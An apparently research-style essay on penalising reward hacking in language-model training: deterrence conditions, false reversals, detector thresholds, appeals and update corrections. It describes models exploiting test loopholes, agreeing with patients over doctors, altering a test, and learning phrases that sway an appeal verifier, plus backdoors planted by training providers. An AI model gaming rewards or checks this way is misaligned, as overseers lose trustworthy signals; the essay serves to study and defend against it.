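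Such a ratio is much easier to defend for a hack that the model can repeat thousands of times than for a vague suspicion about an unfamiliar solution. A designer could therefore set a low bar for evidence of a known, repeatable exploit and a high one for everything else.

In the equation by Rad and colleagues, how fast a model learns depends on J/σ, not J alone, where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. False reversals increase σ when most work is honest. On a task where 5% of the rewarded responses are undeserved, J/σ is 3.4 for the majority rule and 3.2 for the unanimous one, so the majority rule's large lead in J nearly disappears. When only 2% are undeserved, the unanimous rule leads, 4.9 to 4.2. The best rule by this measure therefore becomes stricter as hacking becomes rarer.

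These calculations assume independent, random mistakes, and nobody appears to have measured C_f or C_m in a real training run. A trainer could estimate their ratio by training copies of a small model from the same starting point, one with a known number of false reversals and another with the same number of missed reversals. Comparing the copies' later accuracy and hacking would show which mistake did more harm.

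## How large should a reversal be when it may be mistaken?

A reversal has to be large enough to make honest work a better choice than cheating. But some honest work loses its reward by mistake, and if the average loss is too large, a model that can decline a task does better by declining. A penalty therefore has a lower and an upper limit, and false clawbacks bring those limits closer together.

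### The two limits

Let R be the provisional reward and L the penalty that a reversal adds to the lost reward, so that each reversal costs R + L. Honest work costs c, and cheating costs less by an amount d. On average, the three options earn:

- honest work: R − α(R + L) − c
- cheating: R − τ(R + L) − (c − d)
- not trying: 0

Honest work beats cheating when (τ − α)(R + L) > d (the deterrence condition), and it beats not trying when R − α(R + L) > c (the participation condition).

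Suppose the reward R is 10, honest work costs 4 and cheating costs 1, so cheating saves d = 3. Suppose also that the later evaluation reverses the reward for 30% of cheating (τ = 0.3) and 10% of honest work (α = 0.1). Deterring cheating then requires the total loss from a reversal, R + L, to be above 15, and keeping honest work worthwhile requires it to be below 60. Any penalty L between 5 and 50 satisfies both. If α rises to 0.25, L must be above 50 to deter cheating and below 14 to keep honest work worthwhile, so no penalty works.

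| False-reversal rate (α) | Penalty must exceed | Penalty must stay below | Smallest reward for which some penalty works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | No limit | 4 |
| 5% | 2 | 110 | 4.6 |
| 10% | 5 | 50 | 5.5 |
| 15% | 10 | 30 | 7 |
| 20% | 20 | 20 (none works) | 10 |
| 25% | 50 | 14 (none works) | 19 |

The last column comes from combining the two conditions. A suitable penalty exists only if

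R > c + αd/(τ − α).

At an α of 25%, the reward has to exceed 19. Raising it to 20 and setting the penalty at 41 narrowly satisfies both conditions. On average, honest work earns 0.75, cheating earns 0.70 and not trying earns 0. A slightly higher α would reverse the order.

The designer could also keep the reward at 10 and improve the evidence, either by lowering α from 25% to just under 20% or by raising τ from 30% to just over 37.5%. Lowering α helps more because α appears in both conditions, while τ appears only in the first.

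A model doesn't get tired, so effort matters in training only if the reward penalizes it, for example by deducting points for computing time. An honest attempt's lower chance of success works much like such a penalty. If a hack always passes the tests and an honest attempt passes a third of the time, the reversals must outweigh the hack's advantage. The participation condition applies when the model can decline the task or choose another. It is closely related to the confidence threshold below which a model should say "I don't know".

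Checking less often leaves the ratio between the two limits unchanged. If the evaluator checks a random tenth of the work, α and τ both fall to a tenth, and both limits on R + L become ten times as high. In the example with an α of 10%, the penalty would have to lie between 140 and 590. Honest work would lose its reward only 1% of the time, but each mistake would take away at least 150 points. The average incentive is the same, but a few early mistakes could do far more to discourage a behaviour the model has just started to try.

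### The same condition in outsourced training

*OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) uses almost the same deterrence condition in a scheme for auditing companies that train models for others. Such a provider might skip work or plant hidden behaviour in a customer's model. After training, a committee repeats randomly chosen parts of the run and compares its gradients, the numbers that determine each update, with the provider's. Different chips round numbers differently, so even an honest provider's gradients never match exactly. The committee therefore accepts differences up to a limit set in advance from honest runs on several kinds of chip. If any checked part fails, the provider loses its fee and some of its deposit.

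With the symbols used above, honest training pays better than cheating when

(τ − α)(R + L) > d + (1 − τ)V,

where V is the private value of getting away with it, such as the value of a planted backdoor. The extra term is small when detection is nearly certain. If the provider gains 20 from a successful backdoor and τ is 0.3, the right-hand side in the earlier example rises from 3 to 17, and the penalty needed at an α of 10% rises from 5 to 75. That is above the participation limit of 50.

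Su and colleagues derive a minimum deposit from this condition but set no maximum. With their assumed α of 0.5% for a whole task, a maximum would hardly matter, because at a fee of 10 and an honest cost of 4 it would be 1,190.

That α may be too low for some uses. In tests on four models, honest steps exceeded the raw limits at most 0.433% of the time. The researchers tripled the limits for deployment, but when they set them on one dataset and used them on another, the committee's test rejected up to 1.1% of honest intervals. These rates are for single steps or intervals, and one failure is enough to lose the fee, so the error rate for a whole task can be much higher. If an audit checks 20 intervals with independent errors of 1.1% each, an honest provider fails about 20% of the time, and the maximum penalty in the example drops to about 20.

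### Do mistakes against the innocent weaken deterrence more?

Economists have studied the same trade-off in courts. *Judicial Errors and Crime Deterrence* (Rizzolli and Stanca, 2012) starts from a 1986 result by Ivan Png. A person who cares only about how much money they will have on average obeys the law if the gain from the crime is less than the fine multiplied by the difference between a guilty person's chance of punishment and an innocent person's. Convicting one more innocent person therefore weakens deterrence exactly as much as acquitting one more guilty person. Other economists later adopted this view, including Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell, who analysed both kinds of legal error in 1989.

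The equality applies only to the choice between obeying and offending. Kaplow and Shavell pointed out in 1994 that legal errors also discourage people from useful activities that might get them into court, which is the participation condition in another form. Mistaken identity is another exception. Henrik Lando argued in 2006 that punishing the wrong person for a real crime doesn't weaken deterrence, because people run that risk whether or not they offend. Similarly, a training system that sometimes deducts points from the wrong response would take about as much from hacks as from honest work. The gap between their rewards would hardly change, but honest work would still earn less.

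Rizzolli and Stanca also give reasons why punishing the innocent might harm deterrence more than acquitting the guilty. People who dislike risk feel a fine more when they have less money, and an innocent person has no stolen money to offset the fine. People may also feel losses more than equal gains, or lose respect for a rule that punishes those who follow it.

Two studies at the University of Milan–Bicocca tested this with a game about theft. Each player could take €10 from an anonymous partner. A player caught stealing kept the €10 but paid a €10 fine, and an honest player might pay the same fine by mistake. The players knew the probabilities. In the first study, 48 people made choices under all the conditions. In the second, 144 people each made one choice under one of four conditions from the first study.

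| Mistakes | Player's starting money | Stole, first study | Stole, second study |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | €10 | 29.2% | – |
| A quarter of thieves escape, a quarter of honest players pay | €10 | 77.1% | – |
| Half of thieves escape | €10 | 81.3% | 75.0% |
| Half of honest players pay | €10 | 86.5% | 91.7% |
| Half of thieves escape | €0 | Not given | 94.4% |
| Half of honest players pay | €20 | Not given | 77.8% |

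In every condition with mistakes, J was 0.5 and stealing earned a player €5 on average. Removing that gain would have required a fine above €20. Both kinds of mistake greatly increased theft. When players started with €10, fining honest players increased theft more than letting thieves escape did, and this difference was statistically significant in the second study.

The last two rows show the reason for the difference. When half of the honest players with €10 are fined, they end up with nothing, so stealing protects players from poverty within the game. The researchers removed this effect by giving players €20 when honest players might be fined by mistake, and nothing when thieves might escape the fine. Theft then depended on how much money players had rather than on the kind of mistake. After accounting for this, the researchers found no sign of a special aversion to unjust punishment.

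Ordinary reinforcement learning isn't risk-averse in this way, so the laboratory result is poor evidence that false reversals weaken deterrence in a model more than missed hacks do. The stronger reason to avoid false reversals is that they may discourage participation, which the game couldn't test because nobody could refuse to play.

In *Information-sensitive Leviathans* (Nicklisch, Grechenig and Thöni, 2016), players could refuse a punishment rule by choosing a group with a different one. The researchers varied how well players could observe each other's contributions. The popularity of a central punisher depended on this and on whether cooperative players escaped punishment.

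### When punishment costs more than it gains

The players in the Milan experiment knew the error rates but didn't decide whom to punish. Grechenig, Nicklisch and Thöni, in *Punishment Despite Reasonable Doubt*, studied both the people punishing and the people being punished. They put 192 people, mostly students in Bonn, into groups of four for ten rounds. In each round, every player received 20 units and chose how many to put into a common fund. Each unit in the fund returned 0.4 units to every member, so contributing a unit raised the group's total but left the contributor with less.

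Players then saw a figure for each other player's contribution. Depending on the group, the figure was correct every time, 90% of the time or half the time. Wrong figures were chosen at random. In most groups, players could then pay one unit to take three from someone else.

| Correct figures | Punishment available | Average contribution | Chances to punish that players used | Units spent per punishment |
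|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | Yes | 16.8 | 12.8% | 2.20 |
| 90% | Yes | 16.4 | 17.5% | 2.07 |
| 50% | Yes | 11.3 | 25.2% | 1.84 |
| 50% | No | 8.8 | – | – |

Grechenig and colleagues expected players to punish less when they were less sure. Instead, players punished about twice as often when half the figures were wrong as when all of them were right, though each punishment was slightly milder.

When one figure in ten was wrong, contributions stayed high, well above those in a game without punishment. Earnings in the two games were similar, though, because punishment used up money. With half the figures wrong, players earned an average of 31.2 units per round, compared with 36.7 when all the figures were right. The payoffs imply that they would have earned about 35.3 units without punishment.

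Each punishment point led players who had contributed less than average to give about 0.7 units more in the next round, and players who had contributed at least the average to give about 0.5 units less. Noise didn't significantly change these reactions, so players who knew that a punishment might be a mistake showed no clear sign of allowing for it.

The comparison with training is limited because a trainer doesn't lose a reward point each time it deducts three, and players may resent a punishment in ways that a gradient update doesn't reproduce. The result is more useful as a warning about human reviewers. If people penalise more often when their evidence is worse, a laboratory can't rely on reviewers' doubts to keep α low and needs a written standard of proof.

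Other evidence points the other way. In a similar game in Baumann and Friehe's *Proof beyond a reasonable doubt*, outside observers' decisions to punish depended on the quality of the evidence but not on the size of the penalty. Players tempted to take money reacted strongly to the probability of punishment but not to its size, which suggests that a larger penalty may not make up for poor detection. A larger penalty also changes nothing in some training groups, because normalisation removes the effect of its size when there are only two reward values.

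### The case for accepting many false flags

The best argument for tolerating false reversals comes from experiments by Wong and colleagues on coding tasks with a loophole in the tests. They compared simulated detectors that made random mistakes with two kinds of real detector, one that read the model's internal activity and one that used another language model as a judge. They trained the model ten times in each setting.

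The simulated detectors with 70% and 90% accuracy matched or beat real detectors of equal or higher accuracy, both at preventing hacking and at preserving the model's ability to solve problems. Models can adapt to a detector during training, so its accuracy before training may be a poor predictor of how well it will work. Random mistakes at a known rate did less harm than mistakes the model could learn to exploit.

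The rewards help explain why a 90% detector can work. A successful hack earns 3.5 points, and a flag deducts 3.0. With a 10% chance of escaping detection, hacking earns 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8 points on average. When hacking began to spread, the model could solve about 35% of the problems honestly. Wong and colleagues estimate that an honest attempt then earned about 1.25 points on average, after deductions for false flags. That figure matches a false flag on one in ten honest attempts, including failed ones.

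Hacking can earn more than honest attempts on difficult problems even when it earns less on average. With the same detector, an honest attempt with a success rate s earns 0.2 + 3s points, so hacking earns more whenever s is below 20%. The model's average success rate on the standard training set was 20% before training. Without a detector, all the runs on that set ended in hacking, compared with 60% on an easier set where the model started at 49%. Hacking also appeared about 70 updates later on average on the easier set. Easier problems reduce the advantage of cheating, d, so they allow a smaller penalty and a less accurate detector.

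A detector's threshold is how suspicious a response must look to be flagged. The researchers set three thresholds for one real detector so that it would flag 1%, 5% or 10% of honest responses in a separate dataset. The actual rates on coding problems were very different. The last two columns below combine these rates with the 35% success rate to show the deduction that would make hacking and trying equally rewarding, and what trying would then earn.

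| Intended false flags | Hacks flagged | Honest attempts flagged | J | Deduction needed | Average reward for trying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 13% | 0.8% | 0.12 | 16.0 | 1.42 |
| 5% | 51% | 9.6% | 0.41 | 4.7 | 1.10 |
| 10% | 88% | 39.7% | 0.48 | 4.0 | −0.05 |

The most sensitive threshold has the highest J and needs the smallest deduction. It would be the best choice if the model had to attempt every problem, as it did in these experiments. If the model could decline for zero points, honest work at that threshold would earn slightly less on average than declining. The middle threshold needs a deduction only 0.7 points larger, and honest work would still earn clearly more than declining.

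This calculation assumes that the detector's error rates stay fixed. The result fits the pattern in the experiments, where light or infrequent penalties failed to stop hacking and heavier ones worked better. Across the settings, hacking was less common when the detector supplied a larger share of the reward signal (a correlation of −0.65). But in 40% of the runs with double-weight penalties that scaled with suspicion, the model ended up giving only incorrect responses.

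A second experiment supports high sensitivity more directly. The model answered patients' medical questions, half of which suggested a wrong diagnosis. It earned 1 point for agreeing with a doctor's reference answer and half a point for agreeing with the patient instead. At the original threshold, the detector caught 18% of the hacks in a test set, and using it in training didn't reduce hacking. At a more sensitive threshold, it caught 75% but also flagged 48% of the other responses.

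The researchers combined the more sensitive threshold with easier questions and used screening instead of a penalty. Hacking fell by 22.4 percentage points, to about the level of a model trained without the loophole. Accuracy fell by only 1.2 points, even though the detector wrongly flagged nearly half of the honest responses. The researchers recommend accepting a high rate of false flags to catch more hacks.

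Their advice suits the conditions they tested. When nothing was done to stop it, hacking took over every run on the standard coding problems, so missing a hack was very harmful. The model couldn't decline, and the medical result came from screening, where a false flag does relatively little harm. They also tested only one model, with 4 billion parameters, on loopholes they already knew about. These results don't support attaching a large penalty to a detector that flags half of all honest work, particularly where hacking is rare.

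### What a false flag costs under each treatment

The harm from a false flag depends on what the trainer does with the flagged response. In the earlier group of 16 responses, four are correct, and one of those four gets a false flag. The first column of results below shows that response's advantage under GRPO, and the second shows its advantage when all 16 are correct.

| Treatment of the flagged response | Its reward | 4 of 16 correct | 16 of 16 correct |
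|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the reward | 1 | +1.73 | 0 |
| Graded reduction, detector 30% sure | 0.7 | +1.16 | −3.87 |
| Screening | None | 0 | 0 |
| Cancel the reward | 0 | −0.48 | −3.87 |
| Cancel and deduct 1 more point | −1 | −2.32 | −3.87 |

Screening and keeping the reward are the only treatments in the table that never make the honest response less probable. With screening, the response loses its positive credit, and the model learns a little less from the group. Heavy screening also leaves fewer responses to learn from, and the model can't learn to solve a problem from a group in which every correct response is flagged.

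But screening doesn't make hacking less probable either. If a detector catches 90% of hacks, the other 10% still enter training with the full reward of 3.5. An honest attempt at the coding problems earned about 1.55 before deductions, so training would still favour the hacks that got through, only more slowly. In the coding runs, screening didn't prevent hacking with one kind of detector and gave no benefit with the other. The medical task may have been easier to protect because a correct answer earned twice as much as a hack.

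A graded reduction is gentler on the harder task, where the flagged response keeps two-thirds of its positive credit. But on a task the model has mastered, a small suspicion has the same effect as a certain verdict, because the rewards don't otherwise differ. If the detector gives every response a slightly different score, training will push the model away from whichever correct answer looks most suspicious. Dr. GRPO restores the gradation because it doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The advantages in the last column become −0.28 for the graded reduction, −0.94 for cancellation and −1.88 for the extra penalty.

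The trainer can also apply the grade after calculating the advantages. A 30% suspicion then reduces the flagged response's advantage from +1.73 to +1.21 in the harder group and leaves it at zero in the mastered one. This protects honest work in both groups, but, like screening, it can only reduce the credit for a hack, not turn it into a penalty.

A designer can treat different kinds of flags differently. Suppose again that the reward is 10 points, and that honest work takes effort worth 4 points and cheating takes effort worth 1. A precise test for a known exploit flags 20% of cheating and 1% of honest work, and each flag takes away 100 points, including the reward. A vaguer detector flags 30% of cheating and 25% of honest work, and its flags only cancel the reward. If the two never flag the same response, honest work loses an average of 1 point to the precise test and 2.5 to the vaguer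 detector, which leaves 2.5 points after subtracting the effort.

The precise test creates a 19-point gap between honest work and cheating. The vague detector adds only half a point to that gap, yet its cancellations take more reward from honest work than the large penalties do. The designer would do better to keep the large penalty for the known exploit and use the vague detector only to choose which responses to examine more closely.

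## Can a false clawback be found and undone?

A trainer can find out how often an evaluator reverses honest rewards by testing it on work already known to be good. Undoing a particular false clawback is harder, because the model may have learned from it before anyone notices the mistake.

### Planting work known to be good

The trainer mixes work that certainly deserves its reward into the work the later evaluator is due to review, then counts how many of these planted cases the evaluator reverses. The evaluator must not be able to tell which cases are planted. If it reverses 5 of 100, the estimate of α is 5%, although a true rate anywhere from about 2% to 11% would fit that result.

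If an evaluator reverses none of n planted cases, the trainer can be 95% confident only that α is below 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is roughly 3/n. For 100 cases the limit is about 3%. When hacking is rare, an α that high could still mean that most reversals are false. The last column assumes that 2% of rewards are undeserved and that the evaluator catches 80% of them.

| Planted cases, none reversed | α could be as high as | False share of reversals at that α |
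|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 64% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 38% |
| 730 | 0.4% | 20% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 6% |

Similar cases also provide less information than the same number of independent ones. Checkers tend to treat answers to the same problem alike (the intraclass correlation mentioned earlier was 0.53). At that correlation, 800 planted solutions, eight for each of 100 problems, provide only about as much information as 170 independent ones.

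The closest published test is an audit of maths checkers in which Gupta and Joshi rewrote reference answers in equivalent forms. It also shows how planted cases can lead to a repair. They report that spaces and punctuation caused 93.0% of one configuration's failures on forms it was supposed to handle.

Planted cases can mislead if they are more ordinary than the work at risk. The verifier that rejected nearly half of the correct answers to the hardest problems rejected only 0.6% of those in the easiest quarter. If the trainer planted 100 correct answers from that quarter, the verifier would accept all of them more often than not. People are usually surest about familiar solutions, so a collection of known-good work will tend to leave out new methods. The trainer can add unusual solutions that a machine can prove correct, and should estimate α separately for each kind of work, using a few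 hundred cases for each.

### Estimating errors through appeals

An appeal sends a rejected response to a second evaluator, so it can measure mistakes on the work the model is actually producing. Cai and colleagues built appeals into training on maths problems. The model doesn't ask for an appeal. The trainer picks the cases at random, as follows:

1. A rule-based checker accepts or rejects every response.
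2. Each rejected response has a 10% chance of going to a small language model for a second opinion.
3. The trainer divides the number of overturned rejections, F, by the share appealed, q, to estimate how many rejections were false in total.
4. With P accepted responses, the estimated false-rejection rate is (F/q) / (F/q + P).
5. The trainer averages this with earlier estimates, giving the new one a weight of 10%, and uses the result to adjust the update.

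Each update in the experiment used 1,024 responses, eight for each of 128 problems. Suppose the checker accepts 400 and rejects 624, and the second verifier overturns 15 of 62 appeals. The trainer then estimates 150 false rejections and a rate of 150/(400 + 150), or 27%. Chance alone could easily move that figure by five points in a single batch, so the trainer averages it across batches.

Averaging doesn't remove the second verifier's mistakes. If only 100 of the 624 rejected answers were correct, the true rate would be 20%. A second verifier that accepted all 100, but also a tenth of the wrong answers, would produce an estimate of about 28%.

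The same formula works for clawbacks, with reversed and kept rewards in place of rejected and accepted answers. It assumes that every kept reward was deserved, so missed hacks make the estimate slightly too low.

### Correcting the update

Cai and colleagues use the estimated error rates in two alternative corrections. Let r be 1 if the reward survives and 0 if it doesn't. The backward correction replaces r with

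(r − (1 − τ)) / (τ − α).

With α = 0.2 and τ = 0.9, a surviving reward becomes 1.29 and a cancelled one becomes −0.14. A deserving response then earns 1 on average and an undeserving one earns 0, as they would under a perfect evaluator. But the formula requires both error rates, and because it divides by J, it magnifies all the noise tenfold when J is 0.1.

The forward correction needs only α. It multiplies each response's push on the model by

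r − (1 − α).

With the same error rates, a surviving reward counts as +0.2 and a cancelled one as −0.8. The average is zero for deserving responses and −0.7 for undeserving ones. Training therefore makes undeserving responses less likely, which makes deserving ones more likely.

Neither formula identifies which reversals were false. An honest response that loses its reward still counts against the behaviour, and the correction only corrects the average over many responses.

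Standard GRPO would also erase both corrections, because each only shifts and perhaps rescales the rewards, and normalising within the group undoes that. Cai and colleagues therefore use the corrected numbers in place of the usual advantages. With an α of 5%, the forward correction gives a falsely reversed response a value of −0.95 on any task. Standard GRPO gave it −3.87 in the group where all 16 responses were correct and −0.48 in the group where four were.

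### How much the correction helped

The largest gain came in an experiment with artificial checker errors that depended on an answer's format. The checker accepted 20% of wrong answers. It rejected 5% of correct answers in standard formats and 45% in risky ones, such as decimals. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 20.3% on six maths tests before training and 17.6% after training on the uncorrected rewards. It averaged 31.2% after training with the backward correction and 31.9% with the forward correction.

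The gains over a real rule-based checker were much smaller, between 1.4 and 2.4 points. The table gives average scores on the same six tests.

| Model | Before training | Rule-based checker | Appeals alone | Appeals and forward correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3% | 31.6% | 30.1% | 33.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2% | 50.8% | 51.2% | 53.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 12.6% | 15.9% | 14.1% | 17.3% |
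| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2% | 41.1% | 39.3% | 43.1% |

Appeals that restored rewards without correcting the update did worse than the plain checker on three of the four models. When the update was also corrected, only two of the four models solved more problems at least once in eight attempts than with the plain checker.

It isn't clear why the correction helps. Rad and colleagues showed that if errors are random and J is positive, the uncorrected rewards already push the model in the right direction on average. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the average update in the simplest case. Their corrected runs also dropped GRPO's usual normalisation, and they don't compare these runs with one that dropped the normalisation but left the rewards uncorrected. Some of the gain may come from dropping the normalisation.

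The paper is also inconsistent about what a successful appeal did in the corrected runs. In one appendix, it restored the reward and helped estimate the error rate, but in another it only helped estimate the rate. If the second description is right, none of the gain came from restoring rewards.

### When mistakes depend on the question or method

Both corrections use one error rate for all honest work. Suppose an evaluator reverses 2% of deserved rewards for answers that use a familiar method and 40% for answers that use a new one, and the new method accounts for 1% of correct answers. The overall α is about 2.4%. The forward correction then gives correct answers an average weight of zero, as intended, but the weight averages +0.004 for the familiar method and −0.38 for the new one, so training still pushes the model away from correct work by the new method.

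Cai and colleagues describe this remaining bias as a covariance. It appears when the evaluator's verdicts on equally correct responses correlate with the features that training makes more or less probable.

A wrong answer key is an extreme case because it can take the reward away from every response in a group. When that happens, ordinary GRPO makes no update, but the forward correction gives every response a negative weight, including the correct ones. These effects cancel over many samples, but they add noise and give the model no information about the right answer.

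The format test also violated the assumption of a single error rate, but both corrections still worked well there. A model can usually switch to a safer format without losing accuracy, whereas it can't switch to another question and would lose accuracy by giving up a better method. The trainer could estimate α separately for each type of task or method if each gets enough appeals. The trainer would have to fix a faulty answer key, because reweighting can't supply the right answer.

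### The rewards that an appeal wrongly restores

Xu and colleagues' small verifier, TinyV, re-checks only answers that a rule-based checker has rejected. These re-checks produced the 2.6-point gain in maths scores mentioned earlier. Cai and colleagues, who used TinyV for their appeals, describe its overhead as minimal. Their runs on the smallest Qwen model needed about 8,000 extra checks, covering 8% to 9% of responses.

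The gain in score doesn't measure how often TinyV restores a reward for a wrong answer. Cai and colleagues tested a language-model verifier on MATH-500 that was probably TinyV, the only such verifier in their description of the experiment. It accepted 168 of at most 419 wrong answers, or at least 40%. During training, TinyV overturned only about a quarter of the rejections it reviewed, so it probably accepted a smaller share of wrong answers there.

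A one-sided appeal lowers both α and τ. If it overturns a share a of the false reversals and a share b of the justified ones, α falls to α(1 − a) and τ falls to τ(1 − b). J rises only if αa is greater than τb. For an evaluator with α = 0.05 and τ = 0.8, an appeal that overturns 90% of false reversals raises J only if it overturns fewer than 5.6% of justified ones.

The balance looks better if the trainer counts cases, especially once hacking is rare. The next table is for a hypothetical appeal that corrects 90% of false reversals and wrongly overturns 10% of justified ones.

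| Undeserved rewards per 1,000 | Honest rewards restored | Undeserved rewards restored |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 36 | 16 |
| 59 | 42 | 5 |
| 20 | 44 | 2 |

These counts apply only if the model doesn't adapt. If it discovers a phrase that always gets the second verifier to overturn a reversal, b rises to 100% for responses that use the phrase. When every reversal goes to appeal, τ for those responses drops to zero. When only a random tenth do, τ drops from 0.80 to 0.72, and the phrase seldom benefits the model. Random selection limits the damage but leaves nine in ten false reversals uncorrected.

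To estimate a and b, the trainer can plant known-good work and known hacks among the appeals. Some of these should be cases that the first evaluator got wrong, since the two evaluators may make the same mistakes.

### Returning credit after the model has changed

In Cai and colleagues' experiment, the second opinion arrived before the model learned from the response. A successful appeal against a clawback, however, may come days after the update that needs undoing.

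A reward is easiest to restore when training repeatedly reuses old episodes. *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) trained simulated robots with a reward model learned from people's comparisons of short clips. Whenever the reward model changed, the method relabelled all stored experience, so later updates used the new rewards. A trainer could restore a reward the same way, and repeated training on the corrected record could gradually outweigh the effects of the false clawback.

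GRPO usually learns from fresh attempts, so the trainer has to bring back the old group of responses to correct a false clawback. Suppose again that a false clawback on Thursday gave one of 16 correct responses an advantage of −3.87, and that an appeal succeeds the next Monday. If the trainer recomputes the group with the restored reward, all 16 rewards are equal and every advantage is zero. This corrects the record, but an update with zero advantages does not reverse Thursday's update.

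To reverse the clawback, the trainer has to apply the difference between the two sets of advantages, which is +3.87 for the restored response and −0.26 for each of the others. The credit may still be weaker than the penalty was, because GRPO scales it down as the response becomes less probable. If the clawback and later training have halved that probability, the +3.87 has the effect of only about +1.9.

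Adding the lost points to a later response's reward may credit the wrong behaviour, just as a late deduction may punish the wrong behaviour. Running the original task again with a corrected evaluator works better, as long as the model still sometimes uses the honest method. If it has stopped, the trainer can train it to imitate the stored solution.

The most complete remedy is to restore a copy of the model saved before the reversal and repeat the training with the correct rewards. This discards everything the model has learned since then, so it makes sense only when one fault, such as a wrong answer key, has caused many false clawbacks. Delaying the penalty until the appeal period ends takes fewer resources. In the meantime, the trainer can screen the response out of further updates.

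### Appeal windows in payments to agents

Some proposals for paying AI agents already include such a delay. Under *RAILS*, a settlement stays provisional, and the payment system must be able to reverse it, until the evidence is strong enough, the evaluators are confident enough, any conflict between evaluators is resolved, and the appeal window has closed. An appeal sends the case back for verification with any new evidence, and the protocol must then issue a new decision. Low-stakes jobs settle at once and have no appeal window.

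In the proposal's main example, a company offers an agent $1,500 to fix a bug that charges customers twice. The agent fixes it but adds a software package without permission. The protocol releases $1,300 and holds the agent's $500 deposit for a 24-hour appeal window. One evaluator, a language model, relied on the agent's own report that its change broke nothing. The protocol ignores that evaluator's vote because the contract requires stronger evidence.

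A similar rule would suit appeals in training. The agent that changed the date test could explain why it had to, which might give the reviewer the missing context. But if explanations alone won appeals, training would reward persuasive excuses. The reviewer should restore the reward only after checking the explanation against something the agent didn't write, such as the engineer's original request.

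In *Operator*, Shi and Joo (2025) propose a system in which agents and evaluators put down deposits. Anyone can challenge an agent's result within a set period by posting a deposit and presenting evidence. An evaluator then rules on the dispute, which opens a new period for challenging the ruling. This continues until a ruling goes unchallenged. An evaluator whose ruling proves wrong loses its deposit.

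For a challenge to be worthwhile, the deposit B at stake must satisfy

B > F/P,

where F is the cost of a challenge and P is the probability that the ruling is wrong. If a challenge costs $50 and an outsider thinks 10% of rulings are wrong, the evaluator's deposit must exceed $500. If only 1% are wrong, it must exceed $5,000. Rare mistakes are therefore the least likely to attract a challenge from a stranger. An agent that knows its work was honest is in a better position. If it is 90% sure that it can prove its case, a deposit of $56 is enough, even before counting its own lost fee.

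Shi and Joo report no experiments. Their argument leaves out false reversals because it assumes that a correct result "carries no risk" for the agent, which amounts to setting α to zero. If evaluators sometimes rule against honest work and nobody overturns the ruling, a larger deposit makes honest work less attractive, just as a larger penalty does. By contrast, *RAILS* keeps a reliability record for each evaluator and gives less weight to those with poor records.

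Penalties can also bias the evaluator. Suppose a laboratory fines an evaluator, or trains it with a negative reward, each time an appeal overturns one of its reversals. The evaluator can avoid the penalty by never reversing a reward, so the penalty lowers α by making it ignore hacks. To prevent this, the laboratory would also have to audit a random sample of the rewards that the evaluator let stand, and penalise it for the hacks it missed.
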